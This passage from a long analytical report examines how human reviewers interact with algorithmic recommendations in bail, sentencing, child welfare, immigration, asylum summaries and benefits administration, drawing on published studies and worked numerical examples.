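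Bail is a better test because the decision is mainly a prediction of what a defendant will do if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than picking cases at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

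Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the researchers used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The study had only 62 judges, so a tenth of them is about six people, which is too few to say with confidence what makes someone good at overriding the system.

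#### Who gets the benefit of an override

Overriding a harsh recommendation helps the defendant, and overriding a lenient one hurts them. If judges do either more often for one group, they can create a disparity between people with the same score. For example, suppose that without a tool, judges would release 50 of every 100 Black defendants and 50 of every 100 white defendants in the same risk category. A tool then recommends releasing all of them, and judges release 60 of the Black defendants and 75 of the white ones. Both groups have gained, but there is now a gap of 15 percentage points between them.

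A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black. Citing Albright's earlier work, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the gap also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often.

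In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear statewide change in racial disparities. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

Overrides can also reduce a disparity. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of a child neglect algorithm in Pennsylvania, where call screeners narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm's recommendations would have produced. An agency therefore can't assume that its reviewers will reduce a tool's bias or that they will worsen it, so it has to compare how they treat people who have the same score.

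### When saying no takes more work

Agencies also influence overrides through the paperwork or approval they require. A Virginia judge who sentenced someone outside the guidelines had to write a justification. But the guidelines allowed both the usual sentence and the alternative for anyone with a ticked box, so the judge could ignore the recommendation without justifying it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for not following the recommendation they received, according to the Kentucky Law Journal article *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor to agree to an override.

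The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests the next action on a person's immigration case. Privacy International, a campaign group, examined documents the department had disclosed about the tool, including training materials. The documents refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. Officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one.

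The Home Office describes the tool differently. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and access to official information, quotes the department's account in a decision notice, ICO's *Home Office* (2024). The department said that IPIC applies business rules, is not trained on data and only makes recommendations. It also said that staff accept or reject each one and have no targets for either.

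These accounts are compatible. Managers can let officials reject as many recommendations as they like while the form makes each rejection take longer than an acceptance. The form may have a sensible purpose, because written reasons for rejections could help the department find faulty rules. But if officials explain only their rejections, the department learns very little about why they accept recommendations, including the wrong ones. It could ask for a short reason in both cases or, if that would take too long, for rejections and a random sample of acceptances.

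Later legal developments did not require the Home Office to change this procedure. In November 2024, the ICO allowed the department to withhold some details of the business rules to protect immigration control. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. It argues in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The evidence about written reasons comes from documents disclosed before that complaint, so it can't show whether officials still have to explain only their rejections.

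People still override a system when doing so takes extra work, though they may do it less often. Allegheny's screeners left a third of the "mandatory" reports uninvestigated, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants rejected figures less often when they had to type a correction for each one. The effect of the Home Office's form probably depends on how long an explanation takes to write, how many cases an official has to finish and whether a manager reads the explanations.

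#### A recommendation as cover

A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person then commits a serious crime. Judges in Kentucky received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. In the 2025 version of the study, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendations made the consequences of mistakes less severe for judges.

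Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences. After the state introduced it, however, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could cite a low score. The researchers think this is the most likely explanation, although they did not test it directly.

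A judge who uses a recommendation as cover may not believe it is accurate, so this is different from automation bias. Warning the judge about the tool's errors would do little to change the decision, because the judge is protected by having official advice to point to. Judges can also use recommendations as cover for harsh decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon after, and there was little change in how often defendants committed crimes or missed court.

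### Is the fear of rubber-stamping overstated?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the court studies should ease fears of automation bias, especially among lawyers. They have a point, because trained people in several real workplaces rejected a large share of the recommendations they received, and the tool used in Virginia influenced judges less as they got used to it. These results are evidence against the claim that officials inevitably obey software.

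Working conditions explain some of the difference between judges and benefits officers, but less than one might expect. Judges have a public role and generally have more independence and time to think than a benefits officer, who has a manager and a queue of claims. But bail judges often have very little time, and *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes them as mostly untrained for the task and making on-the-spot judgements with limited information. Judges are also not fully independent, as the election results show. Allegheny's call screeners had supervisors and still overrode many scores.

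A better explanation may be that these people had information about the case that did not come from the tool. A judge has the charges and the lawyers' arguments, and a screener has the call and the county's records. A reviewer who sees only the software's own figures has no such information, however independent she is.

Whether people override a system probably also depends on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine has failed. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about people, where everyone knows that some forecasts will be wrong. Bail and sentencing tools make predictions, and so does a benefits office's risk score. But whether a claimant earns 380 or 830 is a question of fact, so flight simulator studies may be a better guide to that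 decision than studies of courts.

The court studies give good reason to doubt that every reviewer ends up approving whatever the system recommends, but they offer little reassurance about an office that processes thousands of factual claims through one screen. They also don't show that frequent overriding is a sign of good review, since most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm would have done better to follow it.

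Even the encouraging result from Allegheny might not last. The study covered the model's first 17 months, when screeners still had experience judging reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the model was introduced would do as well. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers elsewhere who had to do extra work to repair problems that algorithms caused, while short of time and under pressure from their own agencies.

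## How people misread scores, alerts and summaries

A reviewer can have the time and authority to override a system and still misunderstand its output. Landau and colleagues list this as a separate source of error, in which a person misreads an unclear recommendation and the decision is wrong as a result.

Suppose the fictional benefits office's model gives a claim a score of 0.87 for the risk that it contains a mistake, and the reviewer reads this as the probability of fraud. Even if she thought the model rather unreliable, she could still search the file for lies instead of typing errors. Warning her not to rely on AI wouldn't help, because she would still think the score was about fraud, which the model doesn't predict.

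### Ranks, probabilities and colours

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but people often use it as a rank. A probability is the share of similar applications that contain a mistake, while a rank shows how one application compares with the others. In the Dutch benefits model, more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, so an application that scored 0.2 was in the riskiest tenth. But if the scores were well calibrated, four out of five applications with that score contained no mistake. The same application could be described as "top 10 per cent for risk" or "80 per cent likely to be correct", and an official would probably approach it differently depending on which description was on the screen.

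Whole-number scales have a similar problem. If a system sorts claims into 20 equal-sized groups by risk, readers can't tell from the group numbers whether a claim in group 20 is ten times as risky as one in group 10 or only slightly riskier.

A cut-off makes similar cases look different, as Virginia's ticked box did with defendants just above and just below it. Colour bands add more cut-offs. Suppose the benefits office shows scores below 0.1 in green, scores up to 0.3 in amber and anything higher in red. A claim at 0.31 then gets the same colour as one at 0.95, but a different colour from one at 0.29.

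People can also take red to mean that something is wrong with the claim, when the cut-off may only reflect how many claims staff can review. If the office can review 1,000 claims a year and colours the 1,000 highest-scoring claims red, it will have 1,000 red claims even in a year with hardly any errors.

### Why most flagged claims can be honest

Suppose the office buys software that flags possible fraud. The supplier says, truthfully, that the software catches 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest ones. Of the office's 10,000 claims, 2 per cent are fraudulent, a share called the base rate.

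| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, or about 25 per cent, are fraudulent. A reviewer who remembers the figure of 80 per cent could easily believe that a flagged claim has an 80 per cent chance of being fraudulent. But the supplier's figure is the share of fraudulent claims that get a flag, and she needs the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraud that the software catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, the share she needs is

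*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of flagged claims that are actually fraudulent depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. In an office where 10 per cent of claims are fraudulent, 64 per cent of the claims flagged by the same software would be fraudulent, compared with 7 per cent in an office where the base rate is 0.5 per cent. An office therefore can't rely on a figure from another office that tested the software on different claimants.

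The software's overall accuracy is an even worse guide. It classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the supplier could advertise it as about 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

The flag is still useful. A flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, and reviewers can find most of the fraud by opening 650 files instead of 10,000. The harm comes from treating a flag as proof of fraud. If the office stopped payment on every flagged claim, it would cut off 490 honest people to stop 160 fraudulent claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Michigan system, introduced in 2013, whose false flags led to fraud accusations against more than 20,000 people claiming unemployment benefits, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

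A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and decide that the software is broken when it is working as the supplier described. With three quarters of flags false, there is about a one in four chance that the next five flagged claims she opens will all be honest.

### What silence means

Only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims (about one in 234) are fraudulent, so a reviewer has good reason to worry less about fraud when she sees no flag. But she may also assume that an unflagged claim is correct, and the claim from the woman with the mistyped income would probably be unflagged too.

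A person can question the message in an alert, but the absence of an alert looks the same whatever caused it. The software may have checked the claim and found nothing, the score may have fallen just below the cut-off, the payslip scan may have been unreadable, or the checking service may have been down.

Some students in the flight simulator missed events that their aid did not announce. They may have taken its silence to mean that nothing was wrong, or they may have stopped looking at the gauges. A clearer display could correct the first problem but might do little about the second.

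### Do explanations help people find errors?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, tested an apparent remedy for misreading, which is to show people the system's reasons. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, using photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict. Three car experts had established the right answers. Half the participants also saw short explanations written by the AI. In a separate split, half also saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

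| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, which was statistically significant. But the gain came from people following correct advice more often. They were no better at catching wrong advice, and the small fall in how often they caught it, shown in the table, could be due to chance.

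The separate verdicts made people significantly worse at catching wrong advice. The share of correct decisions still rose slightly, though not significantly, because people agreed with the AI more often and it was right 75 per cent of the time. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the separate verdicts would lower the share of correct decisions once the AI was right less than about 55 per cent of the time.

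People followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdict based on the photograph agreed with the one based on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts matched, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change people's decisions.

Outside an experiment, agreement between two sources is often good evidence, so the participants' reaction was understandable. But agreement can mislead people who don't check whether the sources are independent. In the fictional office, a single typing error can put the income of 830 into the rules engine's result, the risk score and the summary.

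*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations with the AI's answer helped no more than showing the answer alone. However, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did help on logic problems from the US law school admission test. They led to the highest accuracy and the most recovery from errors, ahead of both expert-written explanations and displays of probability. One of the paper's three studies, which revealed the AI's support in stages, also found that predictions and explanations can affect people's accuracy and confidence differently. A reviewer who feels more confident after reading an explanation may therefore not be more accurate.

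The type of task probably explains much of the conflict. People can check the answer to a logic problem using only what is on the page, but they can't check the value of a used car that way. On this view, a benefits reviewer who has the payslip can check "income 830, limit 500" against it. She can do much less with "claims with these features often contain mistakes", however clearly the software displays it.

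### Britain's asylum summaries

Readers of a generated summary may assume that anything it omits is also missing from the file. For example, an asylum claimant might say in her interview that the police arrested her brother, and the summary might leave this out. If her lawyer later mentions the arrest, an official who has read only the summary may think she invented it to strengthen her case. A summary can also change "I think it was March" to "in March", which makes a document dated April seem to contradict her account.

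The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a 2024 pilot with two eight-week phases. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. According to their own logs, those with summaries took on average 23 minutes (32 per cent) less time to review a transcript.

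Specialists checked all the summaries before the decision-makers saw them, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Quality checks on a sample of cases then found a similar share of sound decisions with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that specialists have approved, but it can't show whether decision-makers would notice a bad summary, because the specialists had already taken the bad ones out.

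The pilot's evidence on confidence is thin because only 26 people answered the evaluation survey. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The 23 per cent who were not fully confident in the summaries would be six people. No interviewee thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, although people are not always aware of such influence.

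The service used for comparison also had serious problems already. Britain's borders inspector, in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculated that only 54 per cent of sampled decisions met the satisfactory standard in the year to October 2025 (the Home Office's own figure was 62 per cent). In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84 per cent said senior managers put quantity before quality.

#### Checks after the rollout

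The minister Alex Norris said on 20 April 2026 that the summary tool was not yet in operational use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Open Rights Group's investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, puts the tool's rollout to all asylum caseworkers in the same month. The group campaigns for digital rights and against AI in immigration decisions. The tool uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

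Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 45 of them (22 per cent) at the first stage. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but they were measured by a different standard. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's marking rule. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this can't fail a summary on its own. The pilot's 9 per cent did include summaries with missing information. The newer figures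 may therefore undercount omissions, which are the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice.

Open Rights Group objects that the department checked only about 0.3 per cent of summaries. The group based this figure on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. A sample of 203, if random, would be large enough to estimate the first-stage failure rate of 22 per cent to within about 6 percentage points. The objection is stronger if the checks are seen as protection against faulty summaries, because nearly every summary now reaches a caseworker without the specialist review that every summary had in the pilot.

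The Home Office's main safeguard is that decision-makers must read all the evidence, as a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* explains. Illingworth replies that the pilot measured the 23 minutes as time saved on reviewing transcripts, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That is slightly too strong, because someone who knows the outline of a case can read a transcript faster without skipping anything. But they can also skim pages about things the summary left out, and the evaluation did not measure whether decision-makers read faster or skimmed.

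The claimant would be best able to spot an omission, but Illingworth notes that claimants never see the summary. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The most useful addition would be a test that gives caseworkers some summaries with known omissions and counts how many they catch.

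It would also help to know how many summaries written by people would fail the same checks. Landymore's *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees* reports on an older trial for Australia's financial regulator that compared AI and human summaries. Blind assessors scored the human summaries significantly higher. Language models have improved so much since then that the trial's method is now more useful than its result.

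### A tool that staff liked

Staff satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether a tool helps. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's unemployment benefits agency on a language model that suggests follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight officials drafted questionnaires for past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

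All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers also found no overall improvement in quality. Two officials who said the tool often helped them find new topics did write better questionnaires with it, so it may help some people more than others.

Comparing the model's drafts with the agency's old files would have been misleading on its own. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires staff had originally sent, by 54 to 31 per cent. But they also preferred the drafts that officials wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 to 26 per cent. These officials may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they had no backlog and knew they were in a trial.

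Veterans' agencies are now trying similar tools. The US department has listed one that summarises documents for disability ratings and is meant to save claims staff time, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) plans to trial a prototype that finds relevant information in long claims documents, using only the files of people who consent. Colorado's experience is a good reason for both agencies to include a group of staff who work without the tool.

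### What a better display can correct

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance: getting people to consider the evidence themselves, and helping them understand the system and how reliable it is. Misread scores mostly call for the second. Instead of a red band, the benefits office could display "about 25 of every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent". In psychology experiments, mostly using problems about medical tests, more people worked out such probabilities correctly from counts than from percentages, although many still got them wrong. This is decent evidence that counts improve understanding, but weaker evidence that they would improve decisions about benefits. The office would also have to update the figure as the base rate changed.

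When there is no alert, the display could list what the software did instead of staying blank. Staff would act differently on "payslip compared, figures match" than on "payslip unreadable, not compared", but a blank display could mean either. The list would correct this misreading in principle, but staff might stop reading a list that nearly always looks the same, so an agency should test it before relying on it.

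Somewhat more evidence supports linking a summary to its source passages. Some Home Office interviewees said the summaries saved them little time because the text had no references to the transcript. The designers had left the references out to keep the pilot simple. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites research in which whether people could verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they saw an explanation.

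The Home Office's other asylum tool, which searches country policy documents, does give references. Of the pilot users who answered a survey, 79 per cent were confident that its information was accurate. This doesn't show that the references caused the confidence or that it was justified, and the borders inspector later found that the tool's reliability "varied". Links also can't lead a reader to a fact that the summary omits. A display could partly make up for this by listing the pages that the summary didn't use, so that a reviewer with ten minutes would know which pages to check.

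Agencies can also state a tool's limits. Landau and colleagues say that both designers and users need to know a system's error rate, and the Los Angeles caseworkers' guesses about their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to how accurate it was. People who check AI output seem to want this information. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses so that they could check where errors were most likely, but the workshops did not test whether knowing them would reduce errors.

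The Home Office could state above each summary that, in its own evaluation, specialists marked 45 of 203 summaries as failures, and that missing facts alone did not count as a failure. This would give caseworkers a concrete reason to open the transcript. A general warning may not be enough, because explaining errors of omission to the students in the flight simulator did not reduce those errors.

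## Whether human review reduces errors

A caseworker who opens the transcript because of such a warning may find a fact that the summary missed, but she may also misread the transcript and change a correct decision. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the software is wrong and how good the reviewers are.

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the software is wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they spoil. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that reviewers missed plus the right ones they changed, so the final error rate is

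*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without review the error rate is *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

The formula assumes that each decision has two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. When the decision is an amount, a reviewer can reject a wrong figure and enter another wrong one. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad.

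Suppose the reviewers in the fictional benefits office correct 40 per cent of wrong outputs and wrongly change 3 per cent of right ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims with two versions of the software.

| | Software wrong in 20% of cases | Software wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 800 | 200 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 240 | 285 |
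| Errors after review | 1,440 | 585 |

The same reviewers remove 560 errors in the first case and add 85 in the second, because better software gives them fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to change by mistake. The errors they remove and add are equal when *e* equals *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 7 per cent here. An office that upgraded from the first version to the second would see its errors fall from 1,440 to 585, and might never notice that dropping the review would cut them to 500.

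Catching many errors doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested language models, rather than people, as reviewers. A model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors but did not significantly improve accuracy, because it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain.

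### When some errors are worse than others

With the better software, review corrects 200 errors and creates 285. Suppose the 200 are all wrongful refusals, which can cost people their rent money, and the 285 are all overpayments. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an overpayment, and many people would say it does. But if reviewers mostly turn correct grants into refusals, counting errors understates the harm done by review. An office therefore needs to record the direction of each change as well as the total.

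Review also takes time. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review lowers the expected loss only if its cost, plus the expected loss from the errors it misses, is less than the expected loss from accepting the output unreviewed. With the worse software, 10,000 reviews prevent 560 errors, or about one error for every 18 reviews. If each review takes ten minutes, preventing one error takes about three hours of staff time. That is a small amount of time to prevent an error that would have stopped someone's disability pension, but a large amount to prevent a misrounded payment.

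When an agency can't review every case, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends choosing those where review is expected to prevent the most harm. These aren't always the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. For example, a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a person's only income may deserve review before a 30 per cent chance of a small overpayment. Choosing cases this way requires an estimate of the reviewers' error rate, which an agency doesn't have if it has never tested them.

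Agencies also have reasons for human review other than the error rate. The law may require an official to exercise judgement, as it did when Australian software unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. A claimant may want a person to hear her case. A reviewer who reports an out-of-date income limit can also prevent more errors than she would through a year of overrides, although the formula doesn't count this benefit. These reasons can justify review even if it adds a few errors, but they don't justify claiming that it makes decisions more accurate.

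### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

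People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. An agency deciding whether to add reviewers to its software needs to know whether people improve the AI's results. That depended on which was better at the task. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54 standard deviations. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46.

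Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27 per cent of cases in both tasks, so the difference in the last column comes entirely from *c* and *f*. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

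Results varied greatly between the experiments, which used tasks that researchers chose and participants ranging from doctors to online workers. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular office, but they are good evidence against assuming that a person and an AI together will do better than either one alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in experiments from 2022 and 2023, so the losses seemed to be disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated sequel to the 2024 analysis, again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the losses have grown. Only 171 of the sequel's 1,955 comparisons with people working alone also measured the AI alone, so most of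 the newer research can't show whether people reduce an AI's errors.

Reviewers can lose the benefit of an AI's predictions by trusting them too little as well as too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors over time

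The formula treats *c* as fixed, but as the software improves, people may check less and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If *c* fell from 40 to 20 per cent in the office with the better software, review would leave 685 errors instead of 585. However, reviewers who check less probably also change fewer correct outputs. If *f* fell to 0.5 per cent at the same time, about 450 errors would remain, slightly better than no review.

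Boredom can make this worse. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but a redesigned interface did not resolve their doubts about whether the work mattered. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught.

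#### Do people lose the skill?

A reviewer who stops doing a task may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight growths in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it.

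In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures without AI and 25.3 per cent of those with it. A trial that began after AI was introduced would have shown a gain of about 3 percentage points from using it, even though detection was no better than before.

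Six percentage points is a large drop, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The comparison was not randomised, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The doctors were also much busier in the second, when the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues note that the heavier workload may have distorted the result. They also found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas.

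A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but afterwards they were not significantly better or worse than at the start.

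Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a modest loss of skill. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, so they may not have relied on it much. The Polish doctors may have picked up a temporary habit rather than lost a skill, because they were still using AI on other days when their unaided results fell. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Skill loss is therefore a plausible but not established risk for benefits offices, particularly for new staff who have never decided claims unaided.

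#### Less time for each case

Even skilled reviewers catch fewer errors when they have to hurry. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he was discussing IT work, not benefit decisions, although his department oversees the food assistance programme SNAP. In the work he described, AI agents with minimal privileges would act on closely monitored networks and report back to staff. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop, speaking at the same event.

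Rojas's complaint about resources still applies to offices that decide claims. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 hours a year for review. If reviewers check all 10,000 claims, they have six minutes for each and might correct only 100 of the better software's 500 errors. If the office could instead pick 2,000 claims containing half the errors, reviewers would have 30 minutes for each. Correcting 70 per cent of the errors in those claims would fix 175, and reviewers would see far fewer correct outputs that they might wrongly change. But nobody would check the other 8,000 claims, which would contain the remaining 250 errors.

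Selective review also depends more on the single check that each selected case gets. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a scheme where AI flagged some food assistance cases for correction and the rest remained eligible for ordinary review. The scheme performed slightly worse when people failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI missed errors. Ordinary review could still find an error the AI missed, but a flagged case got no further review after a failed correction.

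### Poland's rarely used override

An agency can't tell whether its reviewers help if it knows only how often they override the software. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a rule-based program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It scored the answers to 24 questions, 16 of which a counsellor filled in during an interview. The program put about a third of people in the third profile, which left most of them with no real help.

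*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. That rate alone doesn't show what share of the program's mistakes they corrected. They may have caught every mistake if the program was wrong in 0.58 per cent of cases, but if it was wrong in 10 per cent, they corrected at most about 6 per cent of its mistakes.

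The second explanation is closer to what researchers found in the job centres. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the screen warned that the system registered every change. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and by that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that staff also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a change. Of these staff, 49.3 per cent had used the override at least once, so they knew how to use it.

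Counsellors also influenced results in ways that the override rate did not measure. The program offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work. Homelessness was not among them, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that counsellors sometimes chose answers to influence the profile. If a counsellor got the profile she wanted this way, the system would record that she had agreed with it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors worked around the program like this even though they were reluctant to correct it openly.

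Agreement with the profiling did not imply approval of it. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the program failed basic methodological standards, partly because its data were unreliable.

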